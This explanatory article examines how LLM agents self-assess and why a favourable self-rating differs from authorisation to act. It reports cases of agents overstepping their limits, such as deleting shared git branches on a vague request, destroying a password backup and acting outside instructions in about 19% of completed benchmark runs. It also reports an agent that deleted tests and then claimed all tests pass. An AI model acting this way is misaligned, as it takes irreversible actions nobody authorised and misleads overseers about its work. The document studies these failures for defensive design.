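# Self-assessment and the authorisation of actions in LLM agents

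## How an agent acts, and why judging an action differs from permitting it

An LLM agent is a large language model joined to software that carries out what the model writes. The model only produces text, but the software can act on that text to delete files, send messages or change records. People now use such agents for programming, office work, shopping and travel, and often let them run for many steps at a time.

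Many agents also judge their own work. A model may rate how likely a plan is to succeed or how risky a command looks, or check afterwards whether the result is right. These judgements are self-assessments. Authorisation is the decision that an agent may carry out a particular action under authority someone has granted. Some systems treat a favourable self-assessment as permission to act. This mistake is easy to make because a judgement and a permission can both be a "yes" given just before the action.

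### The control loop

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. A user asked the coding agent to "clean up old branches." In git, the program most software teams use to track changes, a branch is a named line of work. Local branches exist only on a developer's machine, while remote branches are on a server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete the matches.

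Each of those steps went round the same control loop. In outline:

1. A program around the model, usually called the harness, sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, such as one that runs shell commands.
2. The model returns text. Part of it is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Here the tool is the shell and the argument is a command that lists the branches on the server.
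3. The harness reads the tool call and runs the command.
4. The harness adds the output, a list of branch names, to the record of the conversation.
5. The harness sends the whole record back, because the model retains nothing between calls. The model returns another tool call, this time one that deletes.
6. The loop repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool call in it.

The model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, and OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same division of labour, with the code running on the application's side. The machinery can be very small. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a working agent for teaching purposes whose entire loop takes 18 lines of code. One line obtains the next tool request from the model and a later line runs it. Between them, apart from a check for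 whether the model has finished, there is only a line that prints the request on the screen. (Valente's agent is fairly harmless for a different reason: its tools list, read and search files and run tests, and none of them deletes anything.)

The deletion command takes effect at step 3. Until then it is only text, and anyone could discard it without affecting the branches. Then the shell starts git, git presents the user's stored credential to the server, and the server removes the branches. None of this software receives the user's request. The server checks whether the account has the right to delete branches, but the result doesn't depend on what the user asked the agent to do.

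A gate is a step that an action must pass before it is executed, so it can prevent an action only if it comes between steps 2 and 3. Most harnesses put one there. Claude Code by default asks the user before it runs commands or modifies files. Others apply fixed rules at what security engineers call a policy enforcement point, or have a second model decide. If the model writes "this deletion is safe", that self-assessment is added to the record as text, and it can allow or block the deletion only if someone has built the harness to act on it.

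### Will it work, is it wise, and who allowed it?

Three questions bear on the deletion: whether it will work, whether it is wise, and whether someone with authority has allowed it. An agent can gather a good deal of evidence on the first and some on the second, but sometimes none on the third.

Suppose the shared server holds 60 branches and the agent's pattern picks out 14 that nobody has changed for six months. The agent has good evidence for predicting whether it can delete them. Harmless commands return each branch's exact name, dates and last author, and Git offers a dry run, which shows what a command would do without doing it. If the credential has worked all morning, the agent might put the chance of a successful deletion at 98%, and that could be a good estimate.

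It is harder for the agent to judge whether deleting the branches is wise. It can check which of the 14 branches have been merged, that is, copied into the main line of work. Suppose 11 have been, so deleting them loses little. The other three hold changes that exist nowhere else on the server. Their authors may still have copies on their laptops, but the agent cannot check.

Permission depends on facts about people, such as whether the user meant local or shared branches, whether "old" meant untouched, merged or left over from the last release, and whether the user is entitled to delete a colleague's work. The agent cannot settle these questions from the branches' dates and names, or by raising its estimate of success from 98% to 99.9%. Anthropic's reasons for blocking the command did not concern whether it would have run: the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible,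 and the user may have meant only local branches.

The questions can also have different answers in other cases. A user might list all 14 branches by name and order their deletion, and the server might still refuse because an administrator has protected two of them. Or the user might order the removal of the three unmerged branches and later regret it. A good agent would first warn the user that removing them may be unwise, even though the user has every right to order it.

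An agent can sometimes know what is permitted. If the team's written rules let any developer delete merged branches after 90 days, the agent can read them and know that it may delete the 11 merged branches. Agents also have to interpret their instructions, because every useful delegation leaves things unsaid. Someone who asks for a tidy-up does not want to approve each file, and an agent that took silence as prohibition would be useless. But interpreting a grant of permission is different from issuing one. When the agent reads "clean up old branches" as covering the shared server, it is guessing about a decision that belongs to somebody else, and if the guess is wrong, the deletion is unauthorised however sensible the reasoning looked.

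There is now direct evidence that agents can complete a task and still do things they were not permitted to do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases of agents overstepping their instructions and expands them into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions lie outside it. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum, but posting on the forum from the user's account is out of bounds. The researchers left the forbidden actions technically possible, on the principle that being able to delete a file does not give an agent permission to delete it. They ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, and judged completion and overstepping separately.

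The agents completed the task in 6,327 of 6,864 runs. In 1,209 of those completed runs (19.1%), they also did something they were not authorised to do. Longer reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. If hasty thinking caused the overstepping, longer reasoning should have reduced it.

The 19% figure should not be taken as a rate for everyday use, although Zhang and colleagues come close to this when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one overstep. The tasks are based on cases where something had already gone wrong, and each contains some pressure to overstep. But the judges counted only the forbidden actions listed in advance, so other oversteps went unrecorded. The distinction between completing a task and acting within permission does not depend on the exact rate.

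*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies how much the agent learns about its limits. It studies overeager actions, which are meant to help the user but go beyond what the user authorised. In one scenario, similar to the branches example, a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one is the only backup of a set of production passwords. An agent that deletes everything completes the tidy-up but destroys the backup. The paper counts an action as overeager, whether or not the task succeeds, if the request neither explicitly nor implicitly authorises it and it either changes something or reads something on a list of sensitive places.

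Qu and colleagues then ran matched pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the prompt contained a paragraph spelling out the permitted scope. Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the paragraph and 17.1% without it. The model's skill was the same in both conditions, so the difference came from information about what the user had allowed. A user who types four words about branches leaves that information out.

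An agent that oversteps can even make the evidence of its success unreliable. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes a worked example in which an agent deletes tests that the user never mentioned and then reports that all tests pass. The report is true, but partly because the agent deleted some tests that could have failed.

### Principals and scope

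The terms used to discuss permission come from computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a principal as the entity in a computer system that receives authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. For agents, it is convenient to define a principal instead as a person, organisation or program whose authority an action relies on. The scope of a grant of authority is the set of actions, targets and data it covers.

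The branch deletion involves more than one principal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) arranges them in layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the service that receives the request. Legitimate authority begins with the user and should only narrow as it passes down the layers, within limits that the organisation sets. A user cannot pass on a right to delete colleagues' work if the organisation never granted it.

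A credential does not show which actions its holder is meant to take. Small teams often give every member full write access to the server because it saves trouble, and rely on custom to stop people deleting each other's branches. An agent that inherits such a credential can do far more than anyone intended. Surapani and colleagues therefore separate authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether they may take a particular action. A valid credential is sufficient only for authentication.

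The full scope of the clean-up might be "today only, delete from the shared server the branches that this user created and has since merged". The user's message had only a verb, an adjective and a noun, so somebody or something has to fill in the rest. The design question for the whole field is who or what that should be.

### Four older principles

Engineers faced versions of this problem decades before language models, and four of their ideas carry over with little change.

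Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. For the clean-up, this would mean a credential that can read the shared server but delete nothing there. The agent might still misread the request, but any attempt to delete shared branches would fail with an error. This protection doesn't require anyone to judge the agent's reasoning. However, some jobs do need the dangerous privilege. If the user wants shared branches deleted, the agent needs the right to delete them, and the question of which ones it should delete remains.

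Complete mediation is the requirement that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder call it the main underpinning of a protection system. In the control loop, it means checking every tool call, even one that resembles a call the user has already approved. They warn against saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, access is refused unless something permits it. They prefer this default because people report wrongful refusals, which then get fixed, while wrongful access may go unnoticed.

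Separation of duty predates computers. David Clark and David Wilson brought it into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), which argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error in their records than about secrecy. In a purchasing department, one person authorises the order, another records the delivery and a third approves the payment, so paying for goods that never arrived requires collusion. The rule can apply case by case. A clerk may prepare payment vouchers on some days and issue cheques on others, but may not issue the cheque for a voucher they prepared. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a related mechanism, a lock with two keys held by different people.

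An agent that proposes a deletion and then approves it based on its own assessment is like a clerk who both proposes and approves a transaction. Clark and Wilson give these jobs to separate people, who have their own reasons to be careful, but it is far from obvious that a second call to the same model would provide a similar check.

The last idea, the confused deputy, is more a warning than a rule. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users ran a compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating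 system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

Every component had worked as designed. According to Hardy, the compiler acted with authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not show which one it was using for which file. He also complains that the system needed one mechanism to tell the compiler which file to write to and another to authorise the writing. He proposed using capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each name an object and carry the right to use it, so that the name and the right cannot be separated. The user would then have had to give the compiler a token for the billing file, which the user did not have.

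The branch-deleting agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It takes its instructions from the user's message, but its power to act comes from a credential that the server accepts for any purpose. Hardy's remedy would help if the user handed over tokens for 14 particular branches. It helps less with "clean up old branches", because that request leaves the agent to choose which branches to delete, whereas the compiler was told which file to write to.

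### Measuring how often a judgement is wrong

A gate makes two kinds of error, whether it relies on rules, a model or a person. Its false-negative rate is the share of unacceptable actions that it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 40 are unacceptable and 960 are acceptable. If the gate lets through 10 of the 40 and blocks 48 of the 960, its false-negative rate is 25% and its false-positive rate is 5%.

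The two rates have different denominators, which causes a good deal of confusion. The gate in the example stopped 78 actions, of which 48 were harmless, so most of its alarms were false even though it stopped only 5% of harmless actions. It allowed 922 actions, of which only 10 were bad, so its maker could truthfully advertise that 99% of what it allows is fine, even though it missed a quarter of the oversteps. Small samples also make the rates uncertain. Anthropic measured a false-negative rate of 17% for the automatic reviewer in Claude Code on 52 real overeager actions. That is nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

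Self-assessments often come as probabilities, which need different measures. An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If it gives 100 tool calls a 90% chance of success and 90 of them work, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 70 work, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration alone is of little use, because an agent can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing the calls that will work from those that will fail. This happens, for example, when 75% of its calls work and it gives every call a 75% chance of success.

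AUROC measures that second ability. It is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, two proposed actions that overstep might have risk scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three acceptable ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each overstep with each acceptable action gives six pairs. The overstep scores higher in five of them (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Ties count as half, so the agent that always gives a score of 75% has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Dividing every score by ten would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged, because only the order matters.

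Someone must also choose a threshold to turn scores into a gate. In the example, blocking every action that scores above 0.5 stops one of the two oversteps and one of the three acceptable actions. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 stops both oversteps and still blocks only one acceptable action, while lowering it to 0.2 blocks two acceptable actions. In larger sets of actions, a threshold that misses fewer oversteps usually blocks more acceptable actions.

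All of these measures depend on which event the score is supposed to predict, so the distinction between the three questions matters here too. In the counts that Zhang and colleagues report, about 92% of the runs that stayed within their authorisation completed the task, as did about 92% of the runs that overstepped. Completion therefore has an AUROC of 0.50 as a signal of overstepping. Perfectly predicting whether it would finish each of those tasks would not help an agent predict whether it would exceed its permission.

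## Where evaluation steps sit in the loop and what they may decide

Whoever builds an agent's harness has to choose when to ask the model for a self-assessment and what to do with the answer. There are four natural moments to ask.

| Position | What the evaluation reads | What its verdict can trigger |
|---|---|---|
| On the plan | The request and the intended steps | Start work, rewrite the plan, ask the user, or give up |
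| Before each action | The exact tool call and the record so far | Execute the call, change it, ask, or stop |
| After each result | The call and its output | Carry on, retry or repair, ask, or stop |
| At the end | The whole record and the final answer | Deliver the answer, revise it, start again, or report failure |

In the branch clean-up, what an evaluation can still prevent depends on its position. When the agent has only a plan, nobody knows which branches its pattern will match. An evaluation could flag the plan to touch the shared server, but it could not detect that three of the 14 branches are unmerged. Just before the deletion, the tool call contains the exact names and the branches still exist. After the deletion, an evaluation has better evidence, because git's output is available, but it can at most trigger a repair. At the end, it can keep the agent from falsely reporting success.

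Evaluations of plans mostly test whether the plan would work. The prompt in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) tells the model to finish with one of three verdicts, none of which concerns permission: the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or the goal is not reached. Even judging whether a plan would work can be hard. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) proves that transformers, the networks behind LLMs, can learn from short plans to check longer ones in some planning domains, such as those where no action makes a true fact false. According to the paper, they are not expected to learn this for planning problems in general.

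A favourable verdict on a plan can also go out of date. *Tycho* (2026), an agent for the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, therefore checks the plan before acting and again before each step. It builds a program that imitates the game, searches it for a winning route, and stores a fingerprint of the screen it expects at every step. The acting model receives the route only as advice and commits to one action at a time. Tycho offers the next step only while the program is unchanged, the real screen matches the stored fingerprint, and the action is still available.

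### From ReAct to Reflexion

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a control loop close to today's. The agent alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought might break the goal into steps or record that a search found nothing. The paper expands the set of possible actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, and defines a thought as an action from L. A thought "does not affect the external environment" and only joins the text that the model reads next.

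ReAct therefore has no separate evaluation step. The model may express doubt in a thought, but the harness executes the next action regardless. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, ReAct's success rate was 34 percentage points above that of agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. It is unclear whether thinking between actions caused the difference. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resemble the task.

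Other designs have the model plan before it acts. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) tells the model to devise a plan and then carry it out in a single response. A version in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) uses two calls, and the first may return only four to ten bullet points and no actions. *PIVOT* (2026) requires a plan before any tool call, and the plan must state which steps depend on which and what to do if one fails. A plan gives an evaluator something to read before the agent has done anything, although writing a plan is not the same as judging it.

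Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, added an explicit judgement. One model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds or until the criticism indicates that no more work is needed. In one example, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The model criticises it as slow and suggests the formula N(N+1)/2, which the rewrite uses. The model is judging an attempt it has already made, but the attempt is only text. If the draft were a tool call, the model would judge it before the action was taken.

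Self-Refine improved results by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, but hardly at all in maths, where GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on the maths answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gains in maths exceeded 5% when an outside source could identify the wrong answers.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) moved the judgement to the end of an attempt, when an evaluator scores everything the agent did. If the attempt failed, a model writes a short lesson about what went wrong, the harness stores the lesson and resets the environment, and the agent starts again with the lesson in its prompt. The evaluator can be an LLM, a comparison with the right answer or a simple rule. One rule for ALFWorld triggered reflection when the agent had repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken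 more than 30 actions. With that rule the agent eventually completed 130 of 134 tasks.

Reflexion evaluates actions after the harness has executed them, so it depends on being able to undo them. An agent can restart a game, but on the team's server it would have to delete an unmerged branch before learning to check whether branches are merged. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) uses a variant whose evaluator gives a score after every action and prompts a new plan if the score is zero, so the agent learns of a mistake sooner, but still after making it.

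### Does a second look help?

All these uses of self-assessment assume that a model can tell good work from bad without being told. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They studied intrinsic self-correction, in which the model receives no outside information about its first answer. The models answered a question, reviewed the answer and answered again. On school maths problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% correct to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. This was probably because the wrong options look relevant and the request for a review made the model more likely to switch.

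Earlier studies, including Reflexion, had reported gains. Huang and colleagues found that these gains came from using the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model could not change an answer that was already right. With the same help, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%. They also re-examined a Self-Refine task in which the model writes a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words. When they put the full instructions into the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

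Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on problems whose solutions a short program can check with certainty. GPT-4 proposed a solution and a second call to GPT-4 judged it, repeating until the judge accepted a solution or 15 rounds had passed. In graph colouring, where neighbouring points must get different colours, success fell from 16% with a single attempt to 2% with the loop. In Blocksworld, a block-stacking planning task, it rose from 40% to 55%. When a reliable outside checker replaced the GPT-4 judge, success reached 38% in graph colouring and up to 87% in Blocksworld.

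Their counts also show how GPT-4 would have performed as a gate. In graph colouring, it rejected 113 of 118 valid solutions (a false-positive rate of 96%) and accepted 25 of 382 invalid ones (a false-negative rate of 7%). Stechly and colleagues use these two terms the other way round. In Blocksworld, it rejected 15% of valid plans and accepted 19% of invalid ones. Self-review helped the agent more in Blocksworld, even though GPT-4 would have let through a larger share of invalid answers there, so a rise in task success is not evidence that a review step would stop bad actions.

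Those models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and often recheck their work as they go. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 responses to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models, and counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection made up 17% to 48% of the text and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. Some of the unchanged answers were already right, and a check should confirm those. The method also misses any error that a model catches before its first answer.

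Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in models' chains of thought and found that the models often corrected them as they continued reasoning. Even models without special training for long reasoning did this (*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*).

Open-ended work looks worse. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to invent trick questions that obeyed a few explicit rules. Grading models flagged the failures, and each model explained what had gone wrong and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but about 81% of the failures they classified recurred with the same kind of fault, and the reasoning models gained no more than the others. This was more help than intrinsic self-correction allows, because someone else had found the errors. (The graders agreed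 only moderately with human judges, so the exact figures are soft.)

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results for self-correction. Its clearest case is SAT, which means finding true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. SAT is hard to solve but easy to check. Reviewing their own answers raised Mistral Large from 35% to 65% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Graph colouring is also easy to check, but GPT-4 did very badly at it, so newer models have probably improved at this kind of checking.

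The gains shrink when the model has less to check its answers against. On an exam of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 1.2 points. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 spoiled slightly more answers than it corrected. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. But for the clean-up, the useful distinction is between what the agent can check and what it can't. The agent has the evidence to check whether every branch in the command is merged, much as it can check a solution to a SAT problem. Rereading the same four words gives it no new evidence about whether the user meant the shared server.

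### Two loops

The same self-assessment can have very different powers, depending on a few lines of the harness. In this first loop, a score above a threshold executes the action:

```
loop:
    action = model.propose(record)
    if action is a final answer: return it
    score = model.rate(action, record)        # from 0 to 1
    if score > 0.9:
        result = execute(action)
    else:
        result = "score too low"
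    record = record + action + result
```

The agent proposes to delete the 14 branches and scores the proposal 0.98, a reasonable estimate of the probability that the command will run. The harness treats the score as authorisation and deletes all the branches, including the three unmerged ones.

Changing the question to "how sure are you that the user allowed this?" would help a little. But the agent would be rating its own reading of "clean up old branches", and the misreading that led it to propose the deletion could easily raise the score. Self-scores also tend to run high and vary from one attempt to the next. If a bad proposal has a one-in-five chance of scoring above 0.9 on each attempt, and the agent can propose it up to five times, the chance that it gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, assuming the scores are independent.

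In the second loop, self-review can send an action back or withhold it, but can't release it:

```
loop:
    action = model.propose(record)
    if action is a final answer: return it
    review = model.review(action, record)     # "no objection", "revise" or "withhold"
    if review is "revise":
        record = record + action + reasons
        go back to the top
    if review is "withhold":
        stop and give the user the reasons
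    if permitted(action, grants):
        result = execute(action)
    else:
        result = "not permitted"
    record = record + action + result
```

The list `grants` records what the principals have allowed, and the agent cannot edit it. The function `permitted` could apply fixed rules, call a reviewer model or ask a person.

The agent again proposes to delete all 14 branches. The review finds the three unmerged ones and returns "revise", so the agent proposes deleting only the other 11, which passes the review. The permission check then looks for a grant. If the list covers deleting local branches but nothing on the shared server, the check blocks the deletion, and the agent can show the user the 11 names and ask for permission. If the user agrees, the harness adds a grant for those 11 branches and the next attempt is allowed.

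The review is useful even when permission is clear. If the user had named all 14 branches and told the agent to delete them, the permission check would have allowed it, and only the review could have paused the deletion to warn the user that three were unmerged.

An unacceptable action now has to pass both the review and the permission check. If the review misses 40% of unacceptable actions and the permission check misses 10%, together they miss at most 10%, and 4% if their errors are independent. However, more acceptable actions are also blocked. If the review blocks 8% of them and the permission check blocks 5%, together they block between 8% and 13%. Adding even a mediocre review therefore cannot let more unacceptable actions through, provided that the permission check does not become less strict because the review has already passed the action.

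### The cost of watching oneself

Asking an agent to assess itself at every step can also make it worse at the task. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, compared three designs with increasing self-monitoring. In the simplest, the agent states and explains its confidence in every action. The second also keeps those statements in the record, where the agent can read them later. In the third, Matsnev's own design, the agent also writes a rating from 0 to 1 of how much the user has left unspecified before it chooses an action. If the rating is 0.5 or above, the agent must ask for clarification instead of acting.

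Here, as in the second loop, a high rating keeps the action from running. But a low rating lets the action run with no permission check, so the agent would carry out a clear request for something forbidden.

The extra rating did help agents notice vague requests. Matsnev removed details such as colour from half the requests in a simulated shop. The model GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 30% of these incomplete requests with the simplest design and on 83% with the extra rating.

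Average task success, by contrast, fell with each addition. Over five models and five sets of tasks, it was 28.6% with the simplest design, 27.8% when the agent kept its past statements, and 27.0% with the added rating. Matsnev proposes that the cause is "capability dilution", in which the model must divide the limited reasoning in each response between doing the task, rating its confidence and judging the request. In runs where the fullest design failed and the simplest succeeded, Matsnev often found a long debate about whether the goal was clear, followed by a perfunctory reason for the action. With GPT-5.1, success dropped from 32.1% to 19.2% on simulated websites but barely changed on the more structured ALFWorld.

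The explanation is plausible, but the averages support it only weakly. Matsnev ran each design once on 100 tasks per combination of model and task set, and some scores rose, including DeepSeek's on the simulated websites, which went from 1.9% to 13.0%. About 1.2 of the 1.6 points lost overall come from one of the 25 combinations, DeepSeek on the version of ALFWorld with incomplete requests. It scored 54.0%, 56.0% and then 22.9% there under the three designs. Without that combination, the fullest design would have averaged higher than the middle one. Needless questions may also have contributed, since about 41% of the tasks on which DeepSeek asked for clarification there already had complete requests.

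Matsnev also did not test an agent without self-monitoring, so the study does not show how much the first confidence rating lowers performance. If capability dilution is the right explanation, giving the review its own model call, as in the second loop, should avoid much of the loss, because the review and the task would no longer have to fit in one response. Matsnev did not test this arrangement, which would add a model call to every action.

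## How well agents predict whether they will succeed

Self-review can prevent a bad action only if the agent has some ability to recognise one. Researchers have mostly tested this ability by asking agents how likely they are to complete a task, because a test suite or a game can later show whether they did. Forecasting success should be easier than judging whether an action is wise or permitted, since the agent usually has less evidence for that judgement. If an agent cannot forecast its own success, there is little reason to trust it on the harder question.

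### Asking for a number

Researchers first had models predict their success on questions rather than tasks. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true, P(True). They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know", before proposing any answer. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format. Their P(IK) predictions generalised only partly to new kinds of task, where they were less well calibrated.

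Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extended this to agents with P(IS), for "I succeed". It is the probability that an agent built on a given model completes a task, given the information available when someone asks:

- Before the task, an assessor reads the request and looks through the code, but cannot change or run anything.
- During the task, it reads the record of the work so far.
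- Afterwards, it reads the finished change to the code, called a patch.

In one example where the patch failed, the estimated chance of success was 72% before any work, 78% partway through and 92% for the finished patch. Another assessor, told to look for bugs, gave 85%.

Most studies ask the agent how likely it is to succeed at the whole task. The alternative is to ask how sure it is of each step and multiply the answers, but this is reliable only if the steps are independent, and they rarely are. If a task needs 100 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of success, the task succeeds only 37% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey that also includes experiments, gives an example where multiplying fails. Suppose a task needs two steps, and whether each succeeds depends on the same coin toss. The task succeeds 50% of the time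 if both steps need heads, but never if one needs heads and the other needs tails. Multiplying gives 25% in both cases, even though 50% is a perfectly calibrated forecast for each step.

### Scoring the forecasts

Two common measures of such forecasts are expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. For ECE, one sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and compares each bin's average forecast with its success rate.

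```
ECE   = sum over bins b of (n_b / n) × |s_b − p_b|
Brier = (1 / n) × sum over tasks i of (p_i − y_i)²
```

Here n is the number of forecasts, n_b the number in bin b, s_b the share of tasks in that bin that succeeded, and p_b the average stated probability in that bin. In the second line, p_i is the forecast for task i, and y_i is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower values are better on both measures.

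Suppose an agent gives six tasks a 90% chance of success and completes three, and gives four tasks a 60% chance and completes one. The gaps between predicted and actual success rates are 40 and 35 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.38. For the Brier score, each success at 90% adds 0.01 and each failure 0.81, while each success at 60% adds 0.16 and each failure 0.36. The total is 3.70 over ten tasks, so the score is 0.37. The AUROC is 0.625, so the agent has a slight ability to tell which tasks it will complete.

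Replacing every forecast with 40%, the overall success rate, lowers the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.24, but it also lowers the AUROC to 0.5, as any constant forecast would. A better repair is to replace each 90% with 50% and each 60% with 25%. The ECE is again 0, the Brier score is 0.225, and the AUROC is still 0.625. This repair is called recalibration, and it corrects the probabilities without changing their ranking.

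### A test on 100 coding tasks

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted them. The assessor used the same base model as the worker, so that differences between the estimates would reflect what the assessor had seen, not its skill. It could read files and search the code but not run tests.

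| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ECE before | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
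| ECE after | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE after a search for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

Overconfidence was large in every case. Forecasting a model's overall success rate for every task would have given a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The assessors all did worse, scoring between 0.26 and 0.77. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for completed tasks were below 30%. A harness that accepted every patch with a forecast of 70% or higher would have accepted most of the failures.

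With all three models, assessors ranked the tasks slightly more accurately before seeing the patch than after. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from how hard the task is. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the assessor that hadn't seen the patch estimated a 45% chance of success, because the exact name of a setting would be hard to know without a reference. The assessor that saw the patch thought the code was sensible and estimated 82%, although the code was wrong.

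The evidence for this pattern is weak. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the task and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. None of the differences is statistically significant, and all three models would differ in this direction by chance about one time in eight. The paper concludes that seeing the patch made calibration worse, but the figures support this only for GPT. Gemini's calibration improved and Claude's hardly changed.

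On a subset of 25 tasks, the estimates were too high whether a model rated its own patches or another model's. GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches above Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively. Leniency towards one's own work, which *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) studies, therefore does not explain the overconfidence.

Overconfidence matters because agents act on it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, chosen so that the model could fulfil about half. To maximise its earnings, a model should accept a contract whenever its chance of success is above 50%. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour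 after repeated failures and made a profit of about zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to be more cautious and accept only about half the contracts. It earned more as a result, although it became no better at telling which contracts it could fulfil.

### Doubt partway through

Kaddour and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chance of success after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. The average estimate fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. The averages for the two groups stayed within five percentage points of each other throughout. Claude's estimates fell slightly further in the successful runs (46 points) than in the failed ones (38 points). A fall in confidence would therefore be a poor signal for a harness to stop the agent early and call a person.

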